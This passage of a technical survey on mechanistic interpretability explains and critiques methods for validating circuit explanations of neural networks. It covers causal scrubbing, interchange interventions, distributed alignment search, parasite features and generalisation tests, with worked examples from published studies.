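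Zero and mean ablation can also make a component seem more or less useful than it is. An average of many activations may resemble none of them, and later layers may respond arbitrarily to an unfamiliar value. Suppose a model that estimates quantities gives larger answers when one irrelevant component is set to its average activation. Ablating that component will seem to hurt performance on data where the model's estimates are already too high, and to improve it where they are too low.

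In another hypothetical case, a model normally relies on components M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero, the kind of compensation that Wang and colleagues found among the name movers. Zero ablation makes M2 look useless because M3 takes over. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on the wrong input, which doesn't trigger the switch to M3, so performance falls as it should.

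*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

### The parenthesis checker

The first network the Redwood team scrubbed was a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and is right on 99.99% of random strings. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The team had already worked out by hand how the network might check this. In their account, heads 1.0 and 2.0 test whether the numbers are equal and whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and head 2.1 tests whether the nesting depth ever falls below zero.

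They then added claims about how these heads get their information. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 supposedly rely on the first parenthesis and on head 0.0, which calculates the share of parentheses that are opening. Head 2.1 supposedly reads a separate depth test from every position in the string.

| Hypothesis | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The three heads perform the two tests | 93% |
| The same, plus the source of the count for heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
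| The same, plus the source of the depth test for head 2.1 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

More specific claims allow more swaps, which give the network more chances to fail. Under the full hypothesis, a single run can combine activations from 51 different inputs, 42 of them feeding head 2.1. Chan and colleagues concluded that their account was reasonably accurate but missed some pathways or misidentified some features.

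A recovery of 72% looks high because the scale starts at a very high loss. The network is so confident that shuffling its answers raises the loss from 0.0003 to 4.30, which counts as 0% recovery. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, or a recovery of 87%. The network scrubbed under the full hypothesis does worse than this rule, with a loss of 1.22.

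The team later acknowledged that this last result was worse than a constant guess and that they should have reported the comparison. They still considered it meaningful, because a very confident network incurs a large loss for each mistake that scrubbing introduces. They expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess if its outputs were rescaled. That is plausible, since the outputs could still distinguish many balanced strings from unbalanced ones, but it means the 72% can't be read as the share of the mechanism explained.

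### Induction in a two-layer model

The second experiment used a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. It tested the textbook account of induction, in which a previous token head in the first layer lets an induction head in the second find the token to copy. Chan and colleagues turned this account into claims about the three inputs of the two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6:

- The keys, which mark the positions the heads could attend to, come only from the previous token head, 0.0, and depend only on the preceding token.
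- The queries, which determine what the heads look for, come only from the current token's initial vector.
- The values come only from the initial vector of the token that the heads attend to.

The researchers tested the claims on web text, using contexts that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Recovery here is the share of that 0.053 increase avoided when scrubbing according to a hypothesis, so the percentages are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

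The textbook hypothesis recovered 35%. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. The heads were therefore using much more than the current token to decide what to look for. The researchers revised the hypothesis in stages:

| Hypothesis | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Textbook account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads can contribute, but with their attention patterns taken from other text | 62% |
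| Keys and queries can also depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads also act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The second revision lets the heads match a sequence of several tokens before predicting what comes next. The third addresses a side effect of the first. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token. This gives the same output as attending to the current token, because the copies have the same initial vector. But an attention pattern taken from another text points to the wrong positions. The researchers therefore split each head's output into two parts. They kept the output the head would produce if it attended only to the current token, and resampled the remainder.

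Leaving those three heads and the previous token head untouched gave a higher recovery of 91%, but the researchers preferred the 86% version because it is more specific about what the first layer contributes.

In this experiment, the textbook mechanism accounts for about a third of the induction heads' benefit, even in the kind of small model where researchers first described it. This result doesn't show that the heads do something other than induction. The 86% hypothesis specifies which information reaches the heads and by which routes, but its interpretation graph gives no simpler description of what they compute from that information. Its high score therefore supports its account of those inputs and routes more than any claim about the heads' function.

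### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because both allow the same swaps. Strongly correlated features are nearly as hard to distinguish. In an earlier version of the parenthesis experiment, the hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses recovered 88%. Adding the test for an opening parenthesis at the start raised this to 93%, but the researchers couldn't have told from the 88% alone that the first version was wrong.

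A single node in the interpretation graph can also represent different algorithms that produce the same result. For example, the hypothesis "the hidden layer computes exclusive-or" passes for both the subtracting and the adding network described earlier.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) examined such problems in small hand-built graphs whose mechanisms were known. One test used a graph that added four digits in a fixed order and compared 24 hypotheses about that order. On this task, at least, the correct hypothesis had no error, and hypotheses that got more intermediate sums wrong generally scored worse.

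Another test produced a false positive. The right answer was the sum of a list whose last number was always 1 or −1, but the graph added 2 to every sum, for an average error of 2. The false hypothesis was that the graph ignored the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number with 1 or −1 at random. This corrects the error in a quarter of cases, doubles it to 4 in another quarter, and changes nothing in the remaining half. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Checking each input separately would reveal the problem. The risk of a false positive is greatest when the original network performs poorly, because swaps can then improve some answers.

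A hypothesis can give the scrubbed network information that the original lacks. Chan and colleagues describe a game in which a model must guess an unpredictable bit. In easy rounds, a right guess scores 2 and a wrong one −1. In hard rounds, the scores are 10 and −20, and "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't predict the bit should guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, averaging 0.25. Suppose a researcher wrongly hypothesises that the model can predict the bit in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces about half of the model's refusals with guesses from easy rounds, chosen to match the right answer. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6, about ten times the original score.

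To catch such errors, the Redwood researchers suggested letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis wherever they would change the score most. They had no solution for cases where the opponent rewrites the network's graph in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing also faces practical obstacles. The algorithm visits each important node once for every path from it to the output, so the number of visits can grow exponentially in a densely connected graph. It needs other inputs with exactly the same feature values, but a large collection of web text may contain only one passage with a particular first name and surname at several specified positions, which leaves no other passage to swap in. When the feature is a continuous quantity, such as an estimated size, the exact-match requirement forbids swaps even between inputs with almost equal values. The team experimented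 with making some swaps more likely than others, but this raised conceptual problems they had not resolved.

### Whether partial explanations are worth having

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote a few months after its publication that he no longer knew how to interpret its scores. A recovery of 50% might mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but missed many small factors. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail.

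In a later review he was more pessimistic. He said the method had mainly contributed negative results, which had led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. In his view, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and such explanations were not feasible. He thought few others had adopted the method because it was tedious to implement and made their explanations look bad, and he believed those explanations were in fact bad.

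Neel Nanda, a co-author of several studies discussed above, welcomed causal scrubbing but worried that it set too strict a standard for calling something a circuit. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers replied that if a hypothesis is true, every swap it allows should be harmless, so a failed test counts against the hypothesis however demanding the test is. The same developer admitted being unsure how bad a middling score is. That uncertainty matters because a failed test shows only that a hypothesis is not exactly true. Most scientific models aren't exactly true either, and whether a model is close enough depends on its use.

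Results on small networks have been more encouraging. Another researcher reported that hypotheses about networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, held up quite well when checked. Two others used similar tests to confirm their answers to a set of interpretability puzzles. These results show that hypotheses can pass the test, but they don't contradict Shlegeris, whose claim was about models that are not toys.

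In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023, Nanda, Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka discussed how much of a model's performance an explanation needs to recover. One participant estimated that code performing strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what real induction heads contribute, and another thought this was consistent with Redwood's scrubbing results. The sceptics argued that explanations of large models need to recover about 99%. They estimated that, on ordinary web text, losing 2% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics would reduce the model to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% might therefore cover only abilities that weaker models already have, and miss the ones that could make a strong model dangerous.

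The opposing argument was that the difference between the two models is concentrated in a few important places, so a researcher could explain those without explaining 99% of everything. Part of the missing performance might also come from the intervention rather than the explanation. Even resampling can give a component information that makes no sense in context, and it may disrupt a partial cancellation between two heads that later components depend on. The sceptics saw no reason to assume that these effects account for the gap. The induction experiment partly supports the sceptics, because correcting the hypothesis recovered much of the missing performance.

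John Wentworth, commenting on the dialogue, agreed that explanations need high precision but thought they could be much less complete. He suggested that, before understanding the mechanism, researchers could look for a small set of variables that almost fully determines some later part of the network, and so rule out everything else as a cause. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already tries to do this, and that it is hard to reach 99% with a small explanation, even for one piece of behaviour.

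*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate circuits, but reports that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and saw interpretability as one useful safety tool among many.

Changing how a model is trained can make its circuits easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. At the same level of performance on simple coding tasks, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The researchers tested the circuits by mean-ablating everything outside them. They acknowledge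 that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and leave a full scrub to future work.

One of these circuits nevertheless passed the kind of practical test Shlegeris had proposed. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake.

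## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only where a hypothesis implies that the answer should stay the same. But a hypothesis about what a component carries also implies how the answer should change when the component receives a different value, and an interchange intervention tests this prediction. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be using. They then patch an activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Finally, they make the matching replacement in the algorithm and check whether its output agrees with the network's.

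If the algorithm and the network agree for every intervention on matched parts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but still correctly predicts the effect of changing a matched part.

### An addition network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Their hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, holds this sum at some location L₁, and then adds z. One interchange intervention works as follows:

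1. On the base (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 6.
2. On the source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm's intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Running the algorithm on the base again, with the intermediate sum set to 9, gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with the activation at L₁ taken from its run on (4, 5, 6). If L₁ holds x + y, the network should also output 12.

A single match is weak evidence for the hypothesis. In this example, each source number is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so the network would also output 12 if L₁ held x + z or y + z. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but both alternatives predict 15. The researcher therefore has to test many pairs of base and source inputs, and also the location that supposedly holds z.

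Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition in one line:

τ(run(Nᵢ)) = run(A_ω(i))

Here Nᵢ is the network under an intervention i, ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm A, and τ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating its state should give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

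Unlike a probe, this test shows whether the network uses the information. In the addition network, the activation at L₁ might correlate with z, but the interventions would show that L₁ does not supply z to the output. Attribution methods also measure causal influence, but they give each location a single number, which does not show what the location combines.

Geiger and Lu's team also tried the method on a real task, deciding whether one sentence with several quantifiers and negations contradicts or follows from another. A model built on BERT reached 88% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model, but not the LSTM, partially matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results in a tree.

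### Scoring the two exclusive-or networks

Perfect agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs on which network and algorithm agree:

IIA = (number of pairs with N(b; L ← s) = A(b; V ← s)) / (number of pairs)

N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on base b with location L set to its value on source s. A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b with its variable V set to its value on s. In their general theory, published in 2025, Geiger and colleagues treat this score as a measure of approximate abstraction and describe activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing in the same terms.

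The score is easy to work out by hand for the subtracting and adding networks for exclusive-or. The hypothesis is that the first hidden unit computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is their difference. Swapping in the first unit's value from the source input should therefore give OR(source) − AND(base). The subtracting network computes its output this way, so it matches the prediction on all 16 pairs. Each cell of the table gives the predicted output, then the adding network's actual output.

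| Base | Source (0,0) | Source (0,1) | Source (1,0) | Source (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| (1,1) | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The adding network matches on 8 of 16 pairs, an IIA of 50%, even though the hypothesis is wrong about this network. Four of the eight matches are automatic, because the base and source are the same input and the swap changes nothing. Without those four pairs, the score is 4 of 12, or about 33%. An IIA of 50% therefore doesn't mean a hypothesis is half right, and the score depends on which pairs the researcher includes.

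In the corner cell with base (1,1) and source (0,0), this test makes a swap that causal scrubbing would never make, because the two inputs have different values of OR. The hypothesis predicts −1, which neither network ever outputs on an ordinary input, and the subtracting network does output −1 after the swap.

Scrubbing also can't detect when a hypothesis wrongly gives an idle component a role. Suppose a third hidden unit copies *a* but has no effect on the output. A hypothesis that includes this unit among the causes of the answer can still pass, since swapping the unit's value doesn't change the output. The hypothesis would fail an interchange intervention on the unit, because it predicts a change in the output and none occurs.

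### Distributed alignment search

In the exclusive-or networks, each variable has its own hidden unit, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger and other researchers found this in a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers found no set of neurons that behaved like the variable "the first pair match", but they found such a variable after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

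They found the rotation with distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first specifies an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions a variable may occupy. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Rotate the activations from the base and the source into new coordinates.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
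4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

For a variable that occupies a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the patched activation is:

h_patched = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The search changes only the activation's component along v. The researcher then measures the IIA on pairs not used in the search.

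In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and others applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The task was to say whether a price lay between two limits. The best-matching algorithm had two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reported an IIA of around 85%, even on inputs unlike those used in training.

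*MIB*, a benchmark from 2025, compares methods for finding such variables. It fixes an algorithm for each task and scores each method by how well interventions on the features it finds reproduce the algorithm's behaviour. DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to split activations into many rarely active features, did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. The objections below also arise from this training.

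### Entity tracking: from a label to an algorithm

Work on entity tracking shows how researchers can use interchange interventions to go from labelling a component's function to explaining the computation. In this task, a model reads text such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and must complete "Box F contains the". In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found a circuit for this task in Llama-7B. They named its last group of attention heads "value fetcher heads" because these heads attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Earlier groups of heads supply the object's position. The label describes the last step well, but it doesn't explain the hard part of the task, which is determining which object to fetch.

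In 2025, Prakash and a partly different team addressed that part in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container, for instance Bob a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, and asked what a character believes a container holds. Their algorithm gives each character, object and content an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second in the story. It then answers in two steps:

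1. The token for each content ("beer") also carries the ordering IDs of the character and object that go with it. The question supplies the same IDs for Bob and the bottle. Attention matches the two sets and retrieves the ordering ID of the content, here "first".
2. The model uses that ID to look back at the first content in the story and retrieves the word itself, "beer".

The researchers call each step a lookback. Interchange interventions can show whether an activation holds an ordering ID or the word itself, which the attention pattern would not reveal. Suppose the researchers patch the final token with its activation from another story, in which the answer is the second content, "tea". The model should answer "coffee", the second content of the base story, if the activation holds an ordering ID, and "tea" if it already holds the word. The team found the result expected for an ordering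 ID in the middle layers and the result expected for the word in later ones, as the algorithm predicts.

Stories with two characters are a narrow test, however. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied longer lists of paired items, using nine models and ten tasks. When a model is given many sentences like "Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, it can find Ann by her position in the list. This works well near the beginning and end of the list but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models rely more on two other mechanisms. One finds the name paired with "pie", and the other points directly to "Ann".

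The researchers built pairs of prompts on which the three mechanisms would give three different answers, and counted how often each answer appeared after a patch. A combined algorithm that weights all three had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities. The same kind of experiment that had supported retrieval by position therefore also showed that this account, though correct for short lists, was incomplete for longer ones.

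### A patch through a dormant pathway

DAS searches for whatever direction makes the patch succeed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch can succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1:

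output = 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit carries x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second unit is dormant, because it is always 0 but would change the output if anything activated it.

Suppose we now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), with 1 as the base and 5 as the source. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5, the same as for the source. The patch succeeds as if v held the input, even though it leaves the third unit unchanged, and that is the only unit that carries the input to the output. It succeeds because the disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along v adds part of this difference to the dormant second unit,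 which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They applied DAS in two places, inside the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after it, and in each found a single direction that encodes the position of the names. Both places lie between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and most of the name movers, which receive it. This MLP had no notable role in the original circuit.

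An MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside the layer have no effect on anything later. In the table, "connected part only" means the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect later components. For the residual stream, they took that part to be whatever doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

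| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer removes nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that DAS had located something the model learned.

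The residual stream direction passes the same checks. It is also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. DAS therefore found the position signal that Wang and colleagues inferred from their altered sentences, but the IIA was only part of the evidence.

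The effect is also relevant to factual recall. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edit to a weight matrix is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction of an MLP layer's activations. Such an edit can work through a dormant pathway even if the layer does not store the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where localisation methods had not detected the fact.

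Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Activations vary with the inputs, and this variation can include directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation can also have a disconnected part. They demonstrate this on the copying network with the third unit, the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the real one. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector with base 1 and source 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the real direction also fails the test.

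That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so the honest direction passes. But the misleading direction has the same connected part after rescaling, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so it passes too. With a single output there is only one connected direction, so the test can't distinguish the honest direction from the misleading one. The dispute has to be settled in real models. Makelov and colleagues themselves warn that the distinction is artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

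For the MLP direction, Wu and colleagues point out that only 4.2% of predictions flipped. They interpret such a low IIA as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with the 85% for Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that reliably removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Both points have some merit. Requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the MLP direction, but it would not rule out a misleading patch that works through a strong dormant pathway. On factual recall, the misleading patches often did change the model's answer. Comparing the direction with the whole layer is a more useful safeguard, because if patching a direction works and patching its entire layer does not, the result needs further explanation.

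### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

DAS as described allows only rotations, which assumes that a network stores variables along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction, when the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions:

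- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs give the same hidden state in any layer.
- Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order.

The result is possible because a map can in effect contain a lookup table if no two inputs share a hidden state. For every combination of base and source, the map can send the patched values to a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

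The researchers also trained such maps, because a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. They used Pythia language models on the indirect object task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses this variable to pick the answer. With a neural network as the map, they reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. They could also align the algorithm, though less well, with trained versions of the two smallest models (31 and 70 million parameters), which still fail at the task.

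The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step. With rotations, IIA roughly followed the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The most complex map therefore hid the difference between a network that has learned the task and one that has not.

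The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations, which Sutter and colleagues accept when there is reason to think the variable lies along straight directions. The result then depends on that assumption, so it can't also be evidence for it. The assumption may be false, and even rotations sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy. Researchers had a similar argument about how complex a probe can be before it learns the task by itself, and they never agreed on an answer.

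Another remedy is to require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. This result is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some map exists for a given set of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues build their reply on the same point. They accept the theorem and agree that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's behaviour. But they argue that not every such implementation explains anything. Their example uses the earlier task of comparing two pairs. The natural algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair match) and B₂ (whether the second pair match), and outputs "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A different circuit computes B₁, computes the final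 answer D directly from all four objects, and outputs D. No part of this circuit compares only the second pair, but a researcher can define B₂ as "B₁ equals D", which is true exactly when the second pair match. Under that definition, the circuit implements the natural algorithm.

Most people would say that it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to the purpose of explanations, which is to help researchers predict what a system will do with inputs they have not tried. If a network has a variable for "the second pair match" that it uses for shapes, faces and arrows, knowing the algorithm helps to predict its answers to new pairs, whereas a definition assembled after the fact does not.

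On this reply, causal abstraction remains usable as a tool, but support for an explanation has to come from evidence about generalisation rather than from the IIA. The reply also gives no rule for which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits on these maps to differ between kinds of system and task.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that restricting the map to linear functions is not enough either. They describe variables that pass the test by joining two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and moving the activation along the other changes the output. The network never uses the first to control the second in normal operation, but a patch can connect them.

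They chose a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines the number of its verb. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would be followed by "is", and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". In Pythia-1B they found a linear map under which swapping gender made the model favour plural verbs. The model doesn't follow the rule, since it correctly gives "the woman" a singular verb, but it does track gender and has a direction that controls verb number.

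The map they used is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation and then applies an arbitrary reversible linear map to two of the new coordinates. Suppose the gender and verb directions are perpendicular, and the base and source differ by Δ along the gender direction but not along the verb direction. With a rotation, a patch along a single direction between the two, at an angle θ to the gender direction, moves the activation along the verb direction by Δ · cos θ · sin θ, which is never more than Δ/2. The more flexible map can read along one direction and write along another, so it can multiply the movement by any factor. This limit makes rotations safer, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions. The dormant pathway is a special case.

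Their other example is the carry in sums such as 27 + 64, a variable that researchers had taken seriously and that *MIB* includes among its candidates. If a model has such a variable, setting it to its value in 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets more than 99% of these sums right. The slightly more flexible map found a variable that controlled the answer in this way.

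On a high IIA alone, this would count as the discovery of the carry. Three further checks suggest otherwise:

- **Ablation.** Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Other components may compensate for a loss, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't use them.
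- **Geometry.** The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer by 10. For a variable that the model really uses, the number of a sentence's subject, the two directions line up.
- **Other outputs.** The same separating direction can also steer the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

Sutter and colleagues note that the model might still represent a carry in a nonlinear form that their map can't capture. But none of the three accounts of addition in language models includes a carry, so the rotations' failure may have been the more accurate result.

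## Testing labels on new prompts

Geiger and colleagues argued that a good explanation predicts what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and functional labels can be held to the same standard. If a head is labelled as copying whichever name it attends to, it should also do so in sentences nobody considered when choosing the label. If it doesn't, the label is wrong or too broad. A claim about location is narrower because it concerns only a particular set of prompts. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference on 200 sentences about Mary and John, that remains true whatever the head does on other text.

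Researchers test these predictions by changing the prompt and letting the network run normally, or by moving a component's activation into a different prompt and checking whether it has the effect the label implies.

### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect object task discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the usual sentence, so that both names occur twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench". Mary then occurs three times and John twice, so a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would output "John".

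GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in both versions. The table gives the logit differences.

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Both names repeated | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The full model's results rule out "output the name that occurs only once" as a complete account. The rival rule, "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", gives the right answer in every row, but it doesn't explain why each extra "Mary" weakens the model's preference for that name. Repetition seems to reduce the model's preference for a name without determining its answer.

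The original circuit does better on the new sentences than the model it is supposed to explain, because everything outside the circuit is ablated. The circuit's duplicate token heads receive information only from the second "John", since no other name was repeated in the original sentences. On the new sentences, the ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated too, which leads the circuit to the right answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" inside the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

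Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference. For the sentences with three mentions of "Mary", restoring 20 connections brought it to 79%. The researchers needed no new heads, and path patching again identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. The labels therefore fit the new prompts better than the algorithm did. "Duplicate token head" is still accurate, since these heads also signal the repeated "Mary". "S-inhibition" is slightly too narrow, because the heads can act against either repeated name.

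How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. It does better when "Mary" comes first in the sentence, and head 2.2, a previous token head, favours whichever name comes first.

Even a detail that the algorithm ignores can change the result. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) varied the object that John gives away. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts with "the keys", but only 19 of 255 prompts with other objects. The circuit may still have worked on the failed prompts, because they counted a success only if the first generated word was the right name. A continuation such as "the owner" would count as a failure even if "Mary" scored far above "John". They also found a sparse autoencoder feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", that was active on the failed prompts. Removing it did not improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts,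 which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

### Simplified models that diverge on new data

A label replaces a component's full behaviour with something simpler. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured what this kind of simplification can lose. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second layer's attention head looks for the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They simplified this head by keeping only the directions along which its queries and keys vary most, a common first step in interpreting activations, and then ran the network with the simplified version.

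With only four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original network needed. Anyone who interpreted only those four directions would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

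Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but it did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than the training data, where the original got about 75% right.

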